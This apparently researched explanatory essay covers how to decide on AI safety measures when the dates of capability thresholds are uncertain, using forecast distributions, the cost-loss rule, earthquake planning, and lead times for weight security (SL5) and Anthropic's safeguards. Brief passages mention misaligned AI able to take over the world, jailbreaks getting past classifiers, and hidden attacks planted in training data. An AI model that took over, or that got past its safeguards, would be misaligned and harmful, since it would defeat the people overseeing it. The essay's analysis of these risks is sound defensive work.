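# Decision-making when AI capability thresholds cannot be precisely dated

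## Capability thresholds and why their dates are uncertain

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a system's risks change or its developer needs stronger safeguards. The crossing is the moment an AI system first has that ability, whether or not anybody notices at the time. AI developers write such thresholds into frontier safety policies, published documents that link each threshold to the safeguards a model must have. Governments and research funders use the same idea less formally when they ask how long they have before AI can do a particular dangerous or transformative thing. All of them would like a single date, but forecasters can offer only a wide range, so decisions about what to build, legislate and fund have to be based on that range.

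Two thresholds recur throughout the debate. The first concerns weapons, usually biological ones. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, the AI developer Anthropic promised stronger safeguards once a model could "meaningfully assist" a novice in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much or all of the work of developing better AI systems. The announcement described a model that could independently carry out complex research tasks that normally need human experts. Anthropic worried that AI development might then move faster than its ability to deal with new risks.

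### Forecasts as probability distributions

A complete forecast of a crossing is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every possible year. F(t) is the probability that the crossing has happened by time t. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely year, at the peak of the distribution. The 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, leaving a 10% chance on either side. The mode and median usually differ in AI forecasts, unlike in a symmetrical bell curve, because the crossing cannot lie in the past but may lie very far in the future. The distribution therefore rises quickly and has a long tail to the right.

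*Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses as its main example a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and leading voice for early dates. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The mode was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach this level by the mode, so it would probably not have happened by the most likely year. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

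Ord's own forecast is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. It also concerns a different threshold, transformative AI, which Ord defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Unlike Kokotajlo's definition, which is purely about ability, Ord's is partly about effects in the world, which tend to lag behind abilities while people put a new technology to use. The different definitions may therefore explain some of the eight-year gap between the two medians.

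Kokotajlo has since shortened his timeline. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his forecasting group's medians for this threshold had moved about a year and a half earlier. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That range covers all the authors, including Kokotajlo, so his own figure could be anywhere inside it. His earlier distribution implied less than 27%.

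The main cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. However, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The question being forecast has also changed slightly. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had not applied this assumption consistently before, and it brings the dates forward.

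The 2038 median dates from March 2026, before the METR assessment, and Ord does not appear to have published a revision since.

### Why the dates stay imprecise

Capability thresholds are hard to date partly because the concepts that define them are vague. Ord compares artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who see it from the valley can sensibly plan for it and rope themselves together before they climb into it, but once they are in the mist, they cannot agree on the step at which they entered. Such concepts are useful from a distance but become less useful close up, when a decision may depend on them.

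A capability threshold can be ambiguous even when it is stated in numbers. Anthropic once described its AI research threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic had to issue a clarification. Researchers who work twice as fast still wait for the same computers to finish the same experiments, and Lifland and colleagues stress that a given speed-up of overall progress is much more significant than the same speed-up of employees. A company could therefore meet the productivity version of the threshold well before the other. Even when the wording is settled, it can be hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared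 in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build. One day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it.

People may also mean different events by "timelines". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the development of a system with a particular ability, some effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

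Even if every threshold were perfectly defined, its date would be imprecise for a second reason. The inputs to AI, such as computing power and research labour, have grown fairly steadily, and so have some measures of what AI can do. But forecasters can extrapolate these trends to a date only if they know what level of inputs or measured performance corresponds to the threshold.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the full automation of coding show how a change in judgement can move a date. The group defines that milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For a time it relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. This measure has grown exponentially. In the spring of 2026,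 according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58), which brings the date forward by roughly six months without any change in the trend.

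By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The uplift needed for full automation is easier to guess, but the present uplift is still hard to estimate. The evidence they cite includes an internal Anthropic survey that averaged 4x and a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x, a range METR itself thought too low. Kokotajlo settled on 2x. The new method is probably an improvement, but it replaces some of the uncertainty about where the threshold is with uncertainty about where today's models are.

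Experts who take the evidence into account also still disagree. Among the forecasts Ord cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put the median date for full automation of remote work at 2045. Forecasts on both sides of the debate have moved earlier over the years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time remaining until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The range of forecasts has stayed wide, however, and in surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, the 80% intervals of the combined forecasts stretched from years to centuries.

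Recent track records favour earlier dates, but they don't settle the disagreement between the camps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public expected too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short period, and the comparison tests how well people predicted the pace of progress, not whether they know where a threshold lies.

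One group's estimates can change as much over time as rival groups' estimates differ from each other. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later raised this to 75%. By November the group thought that one measure, the acceleration due to AI, was five months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders also drew different conclusions from the same METR assessment. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues think one is likely.

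Another year of data may not narrow the range of dates. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. If progress is slower than expected, probability shifts from the next few years and spreads over many later ones.

### The case for broad timelines

Ord argues from this disagreement that a reasonable person should not settle on a narrow range of years. Doing so means giving very little chance to the possibility that equally informed people who disagree see the matter more clearly, though that must often be the case. The experts whom the public sorts into "short" and "long" camps mostly hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that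 a simple mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

Mixing makes sense there because all three answered the same question. In public disputes about timelines, people often forecast different thresholds, and pooling those forecasts produces a wider spread than any one threshold warrants. This qualifies Ord's conclusion but doesn't overturn it, since the individual forecasts are already wide. A wide forecast can also be inaccurate. Kokotajlo's distribution over dates allowed for a crossing in 2027, but the group's model had nearly ruled out the acceleration that METR later estimated.

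A single year leaves out most of this information. Ord argues that most listeners would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five, when Kokotajlo meant a one in ten chance of less than a year and a one in ten chance of more than 25. If the named year passes without the predicted event, the public may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with the warning. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have already run into this problem with their scenario *AI 2027*. Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

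Planning around one date has the same fault. By Kokotajlo's figures, the next presidential term was the most likely one for the crossing, but a government that prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong. A wide range of dates also does not justify picking the one you like best. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it will not because experts also find that outcome credible. Ord is equally critical of waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which he does not expect to happen until the events arrive.

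Ord recommends a portfolio in which governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against an early crossing, when the world is least prepared, but still keep some slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

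A reader could accept the broad distribution and still reject this balance. An early crossing may be more dangerous, and work aimed at it often stays useful if the crossing comes late, while work aimed at a late crossing is less often useful if it comes early. On that view, most effort should go toward preparing for an early crossing, even if its probability is below half. The right balance also depends on the resources each measure requires, what it prevents and how long it takes.

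### Lead time, safety margin and trigger

Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it working. A safety margin is how far below a threshold a developer or government must act, to allow for lead time and measurement error. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied this idea by allowing lighter safeguards for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A trigger is the observation that puts a prepared action into effect.

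In a simple example, a protective measure takes five years to put in place and costs 5 units. If it is ready before the crossing, it prevents a loss of 100 units. If the crossing comes first, the loss occurs anyway. The units can be billions of dollars or any other scale that measures both cost and harm. The decision-maker knows the lead time, the cost and the size of the loss, but not the date of the crossing.

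## Estimating the chance of a crossing within a planning window

The decision in the example depends on how likely the crossing is to fall within the planning window, the period in which a protective measure has its effect, so the decision-maker can manage without a date. If F(t) is the cumulative probability that the crossing has happened by time t, the chance of a crossing between times a and b is F(b) − F(a). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, the forecaster Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which implies a 20% chance that it would happen in the five years between.

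Ord's Forethought essay splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which directly gives the probability of a crossing within each term. The first column of figures below is Ord's, and the others are calculated from it.

| Period | Chance of crossing | Chance by end of period | Chance if no crossing before | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term (from March 2026 to January 2029) | 28% | 28% | 28% | 11% |
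| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% | 63% | 49% | 15% |
| Following term (to January 2037) | 13% | 76% | 35% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | | | |

A government whose measure would be in use from January 2029 to January 2037 can subtract the 28% chance of a crossing by the start of that window from the 76% chance of one by its end, and plan for a 48% chance of a crossing within it. For windows that don't line up with presidential terms, it would need the full curve or an estimate from nearby points. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so he put the chance of a crossing in the five years from March 2026 at about 50%. His dates have moved earlier since then, but the March figures still show the method.

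### Yearly hazard and updating

The yearly hazard is the probability that the crossing happens in a given year if it has not happened already. It equals the overall probability of a crossing in that year divided by the probability that none has happened before the year starts. The same formula works for longer periods. Kokotajlo gave the next presidential term 35%, and 72% would be left when it starts in January 2029, so the hazard for the whole term is 35/72, or 49%. That is equivalent to about 15% a year for four years.

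Ord's broader forecast has a lower hazard. It gives a 10% chance within three years, a median of 2038 and a 90% chance within a century, which implies a hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6% a year from then until 2038, and less than 2% a year afterwards. In both forecasts the hazard rises and then falls. It plausibly rises because growing computing power and research effort bring AI closer to the threshold. The later fall also makes sense, because if there is still no crossing by the 2040s, the threshold was probably much harder to reach than most people had thought.

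When a year passes without a crossing, a forecaster should remove that year from the distribution and scale up the rest to total 100%. Suppose January 2029 arrives with no crossing and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. Dividing each remaining figure by 0.72 raises the next term from 35% to 49%, the following one from 13% to 18%, and everything later from 24% to 33%. The median moves from 2030 to early 2033. A forecaster can therefore push a median back by years without admitting any error, since an event with a 28% chance usually doesn't happen.

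The passage of time without a crossing can only move a forecaster's median later, so any move to an earlier date must come from other evidence or a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records moves in both directions for Kokotajlo. In early 2020 his median was around 2050, and by that November it was 2030. It reached 2027 in December 2022, stayed there for two years, and had moved later, to December 2030, by January 2026.

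Forecasters who use a simulation can take in new evidence by discarding the simulated futures that do not fit it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates became later, because the recent growth now looked less steep. But the November speed-up was so unlikely under their model that the model itself may be wrong, and they then looked for faults in it.

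### Combining forecasters who disagree

The simplest way to combine several forecasts is to average their probabilities for the window, giving more weight to the more trusted forecasters. Averaging their dates gives a misleading answer. Suppose one forecaster has a median five years away, and so gives a 50% chance of a crossing within five years, while another has a median 25 years away and gives 10%. The average of the medians is 15 years, which hides the 30% chance of a crossing within five years that comes from averaging the probabilities.

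The weights should change as time passes. Of the two forecasters, the first gave a 50% chance of no crossing within five years, and the second gave 90%. If they start with equal weight and five years pass without a crossing, Bayes' rule changes their weights to 36% and 64%.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. Todd scored superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public, and all three groups expected too little progress, so any mixture of their forecasts would have too. Combining methods has the same limit. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted full coding automation with a weighted mixture of three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' uplift and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and they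 all fed into the same larger model, so they could easily share an error.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard method for turning a probability into a decision. *Predictability and economic value* gives the example of ice on a road. Taking precautions costs C whether or not ice forms, while doing nothing leads to a loss L only if it does. If p is the probability of ice, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Precautions are therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L.

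In the running example, C is 5 and L is 100, so C/L is 5%. Suppose the measure worked immediately and lasted five years. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives p ≈ 0.5 and an expected saving of 50 units, while Ord's gives p ≈ 0.2 and a saving of 20. Both savings are well above the cost of 5, so someone who believed either forecast would adopt the measure.

The actual measure, however, takes five years to put in place, and a crossing during that time makes it useless. Its planning window therefore starts after those five years. The chance of a later crossing is slightly less than 50% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 80% on Ord's. The expected savings are now just under 50 units and 80 units respectively, so the slow measure is worth more on Ord's later forecast.

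These savings are upper limits, because they assume that the measure never becomes obsolete and that the crossing eventually comes. If the measure instead becomes obsolete after about six or seven years of use, the chance that the crossing falls within its working life is very roughly 20% on Kokotajlo's figures and about 30% on Ord's. Both are several times the required 5%. The measure would fail the test only for someone nearly certain that the crossing would come either before the measure was ready or after it had become obsolete.

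The November forecasts make that first possibility more likely. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of no crossing by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%, and a five-year measure begun now would not be ready until late 2031. The chance that the measure is ready before a crossing would fall below 5% only if they placed nearly all of that remaining probability before late 2031. Even so, their forecast makes quicker measures look better by comparison.

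L is the loss that the measure would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If the measure in the example prevented only half the loss, the required probability would double to 10%. The rule minimises average expense, which suits a road crew that makes the same decision every winter night. But a given threshold is crossed only once, and a society that could not recover from the loss has reason to act at a lower probability than C/L. Under the rule, a large enough L justifies almost any precaution, so a decision-maker should examine the estimate of L as carefully as the forecast.

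Roulston and Smith (2004) studied a version of the rule in which false alarms make people less likely to obey later warnings, and found that it can then be better to wait for a probability higher than C/L before issuing a warning. This applies to a government agency that needs many companies to respond to its warnings, but much less to a company strengthening its own security.

### How earthquake probabilities guide building rules

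Public authorities already make long-lasting decisions about earthquakes this way. Nobody can date the next major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area. "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow," seismologist Lucy Jones said in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (White, 2026). The US Geological Survey (USGS) instead estimates the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater over roughly 30 years.

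That estimate has gone down as well as up. USGS put it at 70% in *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999), 62% in *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003), and 72% in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). In September 2026, The Inertia reported a figure of 74.1%. The advice to communities hardly changed, because the case for preparing is much the same at 62% as at 74%.

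The latest increase is an example of a rising hazard. According to White, the probability rose because more time had passed without a major earthquake while stress built up in the faults. A long wait for an AI crossing is harder to interpret. Developers will have added computing power and research in the meantime, which raises the hazard, but the wait is also evidence that the threshold is further away than people thought.

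At a constant hazard, a 74.1% chance of a major Bay Area earthquake over 30 years is about 4.4% a year, or 20% over five years. Ord also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%. Anyone who thinks Bay Area cities are right to prepare for a major earthquake therefore cannot dismiss Ord's probability as too low to act on.

Building codes use a more local version of these forecasts. Scientists combine the estimated rates of earthquakes on each fault with models of how the ground shakes, and map the shaking expected at each site. The maps behind US codes have traditionally used the level of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about 0.04% a year. Most buildings will never experience shaking that strong, but designing for it still makes sense because strengthening a building during construction costs far less than a collapse, so C/L is very low.

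This approach can remain workable even when the underlying forecasts change substantially. SCEC's *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* describes a revision that lowered the expected frequency of earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7 in California from one every 4.8 years to one every 6.3 years. The revision also raised the 30-year chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more from about 4.7% to about 7%. Engineers can keep building while they redraw their maps after such a revision.

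Earthquake forecasts have a firmer basis than AI forecasts. Seismologists can count past earthquakes and measure the strain on faults, whereas nobody has a record of past crossings of the AI threshold. Unlike an earthquake, a crossing can also be delayed, by slowing AI development. AI probabilities therefore deserve less trust, but a decision can often tolerate large errors in them. Even if Ord's 20% were almost four times too high, a measure that worked immediately would still pass the 5% test.

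### Common mistakes

Planning for the median year is an easy mistake to make. A measure that becomes ready at time t has a probability F(t) of being late, so a measure scheduled for the median year has a 50% chance of being late. To reduce that chance to 10%, a planner who accepted Kokotajlo's March forecast would have needed the measure by 2027, and one who accepted Ord's would need it by 2029. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

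People also tend to ignore the chance of an early crossing, because they treat anything less likely than not as something that won't happen. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of a crossing within a year. If the measure in the example could have been ready immediately, that year's chance alone would have justified it, because the expected saving was 10 units and the cost was 5.

A third mistake is to treat forecasts of different thresholds as forecasts of the same one. Averaging Kokotajlo's 50% with Ord's 20% gives 35%, which isn't the probability of either event. The same mistake is possible with one person's forecasts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who compared that with his 2030 median for expert-level AI might think his forecast had changed by two years, when the two medians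 are for different milestones.

In January 2026 several newspapers made a similar mistake when they reported that Kokotajlo's group had delayed its forecast. The AI Futures Project pointed out that they had compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but from 2028 rather than 2027.

Evidence about one threshold may also reveal little about another. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and leave open whether automated researchers would quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every field. Progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Lifland and colleagues instead model that later step as more of the same research, so any acceleration brings both dates forward. A planner worried about automated research should therefore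 respond more strongly to METR's findings than one worried about a threshold in another field.

Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's recent ones, are conditional on nothing holding development back, so a planner needs to adjust them for the chance that something will. Suppose such a forecast gives a 50% chance of a crossing within the window, and the planner sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule one out. The adjusted probability is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. However, planners who are deciding whether to impose the slowdown themselves should use the conditional figure, because they want to know what would happen without it.

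### When AI development speeds up

Whether AI crosses a threshold depends on how much progress it makes, but planning windows are measured in calendar time. A threshold that is ten years away at the historical rate of progress falls outside a five-year window. If progress becomes twice as fast, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, those five years contain ten years of progress at the historical rate, and the crossing falls at the end of the window.

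The effect on a window probability can be large. Suppose Ord's March forecast had assumed the historical rate throughout, and the rate then doubled permanently. The five-year probability would rise from 20% to the old ten-year probability of a little over 40%. This exaggerates the change, since Ord probably already allowed for some acceleration, and his threshold includes real-world effects that may not speed up as much as research does.

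The result also depends on whether the acceleration continues. If the pace doubles for one year and then returns to normal, a five-year window contains six years of progress at the normal pace. If it starts at double and grows by half each year, the window contains more than 26. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration might compound because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. A simple extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year.

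But Cotra also says that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress initially requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and that after several months they may need to work about ten times as fast. Tadepalli doubts that AI is helping researchers nearly that much and thinks extra computing power for experiments explains a good part of the acceleration. If so, the pace may depend more on how quickly Anthropic can keep adding computers, and the acceleration would be less likely to compound.

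A planner who can't settle this dispute can calculate the window probability under each assumption and weight the results, as with forecasters who disagree. The planner needs to repeat the calculation whenever the measured pace changes. Faster AI research doesn't necessarily speed up construction or legislation, so a measure that still takes five years to put in place may be needed for models that once seemed ten years away.

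## Estimating how long technical safety and security measures take

The five-year lead time in the running example covers solving open technical problems, producing a design, ordering equipment, building facilities, hiring and vetting staff, testing for faults, and switching the measure on. Some of these steps can run in parallel, so the lead time is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, which project managers call the critical path.

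Suppose the measure is a secure computing facility, with these invented durations:

| Step | Duration | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 year | The decision |
| Design | 1 year | Research |
| Procurement of special chips | 2 years | Design |
| Construction | 1.5 years | Design |
| Hiring and vetting | 1 year | Design |
| Testing | 9 months | Chips, building and staff |
| Activation | 3 months | Testing |

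The durations add up to 7.5 years, but the lead time is five years because construction and recruitment are completed during the wait for chips. The facility would still open on time if construction ran six months late, but a six-month delay in chip delivery would push back the opening by the same amount.

### RAND's security levels

The best-documented slow measure is Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of a scale for protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that hold its abilities). A thief who has the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines each level by the attackers it should probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL4 most routine operations by leading state hackers. SL5 should stop most of the few top-priority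 operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The weights therefore won't necessarily become safe on the date the SL5 measures are completed.

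AI companies are also still far from the highest security levels. In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). These assessments came from different people and may not be comparable, but they suggest slow progress over a year and a half. RAND expects each further level to take much more money and effort.

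### Why SL5 cannot be added at short notice

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group co-led by Lisa Thiergart, brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on measures that organisations must plan years ahead.

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy out a terabyte of weights. But the limit would also force the company's own researchers to change how they work, and might prevent them from training one model across several sites.

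Rooms with access to this network need an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio emissions, and entrances with two interlocking doors. These requirements draw on the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of emissions by a factor of ten billion. A company can't easily add these features to a working data centre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the design stage, and that some features are impossible to add later.

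Chips may take longer than buildings. The draft calls for AI chips that store their own keys, keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt what they send each other and resist tampering. Chipmakers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to be manufactured, so a customer who asks later must wait for another generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks. A company could avoid some of the wait by running only programs it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination, but that would complicate its software.

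Staffing is another constraint. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting technicians, needs a continuous escort. Thiergart said in the talk that US government clearances are too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign nationals. The draft therefore substitutes private background checks and interviews, but leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

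Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Companies would have to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, and nobody can reliably detect such attacks when a sophisticated adversary designs them. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to isolate the data and invest in research, but they do not know whether the research will produce the needed breakthroughs. No one can therefore set a reliable upper limit on how long this step will take.

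Much of the other work can run in parallel. A company can vet staff and negotiate with chipmakers while it builds, but it cannot settle the layout of its sites until it knows whether encrypted long-distance links are safe enough, which the draft leaves open. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before investing in the next. If they must climb several levels within a few years, it recommends identifying the slowest higher-level measures and starting them alongside the lower-level work.

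### How long SL5 would take

Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that keeping SL5 possible by 2028/2029 "requires starting now". That implies that preparation would take between just under two and just under four years, depending on when in 2028 or 2029 the target falls. A company would then have the option of SL5 but would not yet be operating at that level. The draft's target is activation within six months of a decision, while *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the project's host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months.

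This divides the lead time into preparation and activation. Preparation takes years and includes the construction and the chips. Activation takes months and presumably causes most of the disruption to research. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that preparation alone does not slow AI development, so a government can pay for it before deciding whether companies should work under SL5 conditions.

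The 2028/2029 date is a target and may already have moved. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted the option within three years, by mid-2028 at the latest, and thought the effort was already "about three years late".

Other estimates are similar or longer. Nevo proposes a US government programme lasting two to three years, which would begin with a feasibility study and small prototypes. If the prototypes succeeded, full-scale construction would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Nevo's estimate roughly agrees with the task force's, but this is weak evidence because Nevo was the lead author of the RAND study on which the task force based its work. None of the estimates is based on a completed SL5 project for a frontier AI company.

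RAND's view appears to have changed. In 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. The newer proposal is much narrower, covering inference (running an already trained model) with fixed software and very limited connections. The task force mainly has in mind a company whose AI systems are automating research, and such a company must keep training models and running new code. A government that wants to protect one finished model could therefore have a much shorter lead time than a company that wants to protect its whole research programme.

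Anthropic has tried a small part of the larger task. In April 2026 it gave itself six weeks to list the components of an isolated research environment and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. In May it moved the deadline to the end of September so that staff could work on more general security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that by October the company had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had listed the controls it needed. It had not added physical security to match.

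According to the same roadmap, AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Even if the SL5 effort meets its target, it could therefore finish one or two years after AI research is automated. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects that, on the default path, AI will reach this threshold before SL5 is ready. Companies would then have to protect the first such systems with whatever security measures they can put in place sooner.

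### Measures that Anthropic has completed

Finished projects give firmer figures, although most of the well-dated ones come from one company. Anthropic described its stronger ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic was still building these in October 2024, along with slower background monitoring and a system for responding to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards.

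The 20 months may overstate how long the work took, since Anthropic had no reason to activate the safeguards before a model might need them. It activated them without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold. But in the month it finished, Anthropic narrowed the task by excluding more kinds of insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. Most of the planned security controls were software or procedures, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights. ASL-3 is therefore a useful precedent for other safeguards of that kind, but a poor one for SL5, which involves special chips and buildings.

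Automated red-teaming was quicker. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic had been paying outsiders to do this through a bug bounty. *Previous goals* (2026) shows that on 19 February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants together by 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. The automated system attacked three generations of classifiers on eight questions about biological weapons. In the 24 resulting comparisons, it beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

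The human work in that comparison took nearly five months, from 20 April to 11 September. Although the new system worked in days, Anthropic still had to wait for the human results before it could judge the system against them. The company also wrote the test and evaluated its own system.

Alignment research is harder to schedule. On the same day in February, Anthropic set a goal, due by 1 October, of checking more systematically whether its models follow its published principles. It carried out much of the plan, including regular assessments, but tested its own arguments for the models' safety less thoroughly than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. In October it retired the goal. Anthropic had stated "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal and in much of the alignment goal, so its confidence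 was a poor guide to which one it would meet. Red-teamers could tell when they had finished, but researchers have no agreed test for when a model is aligned, so nobody can give a dependable lead time for alignment as a whole.

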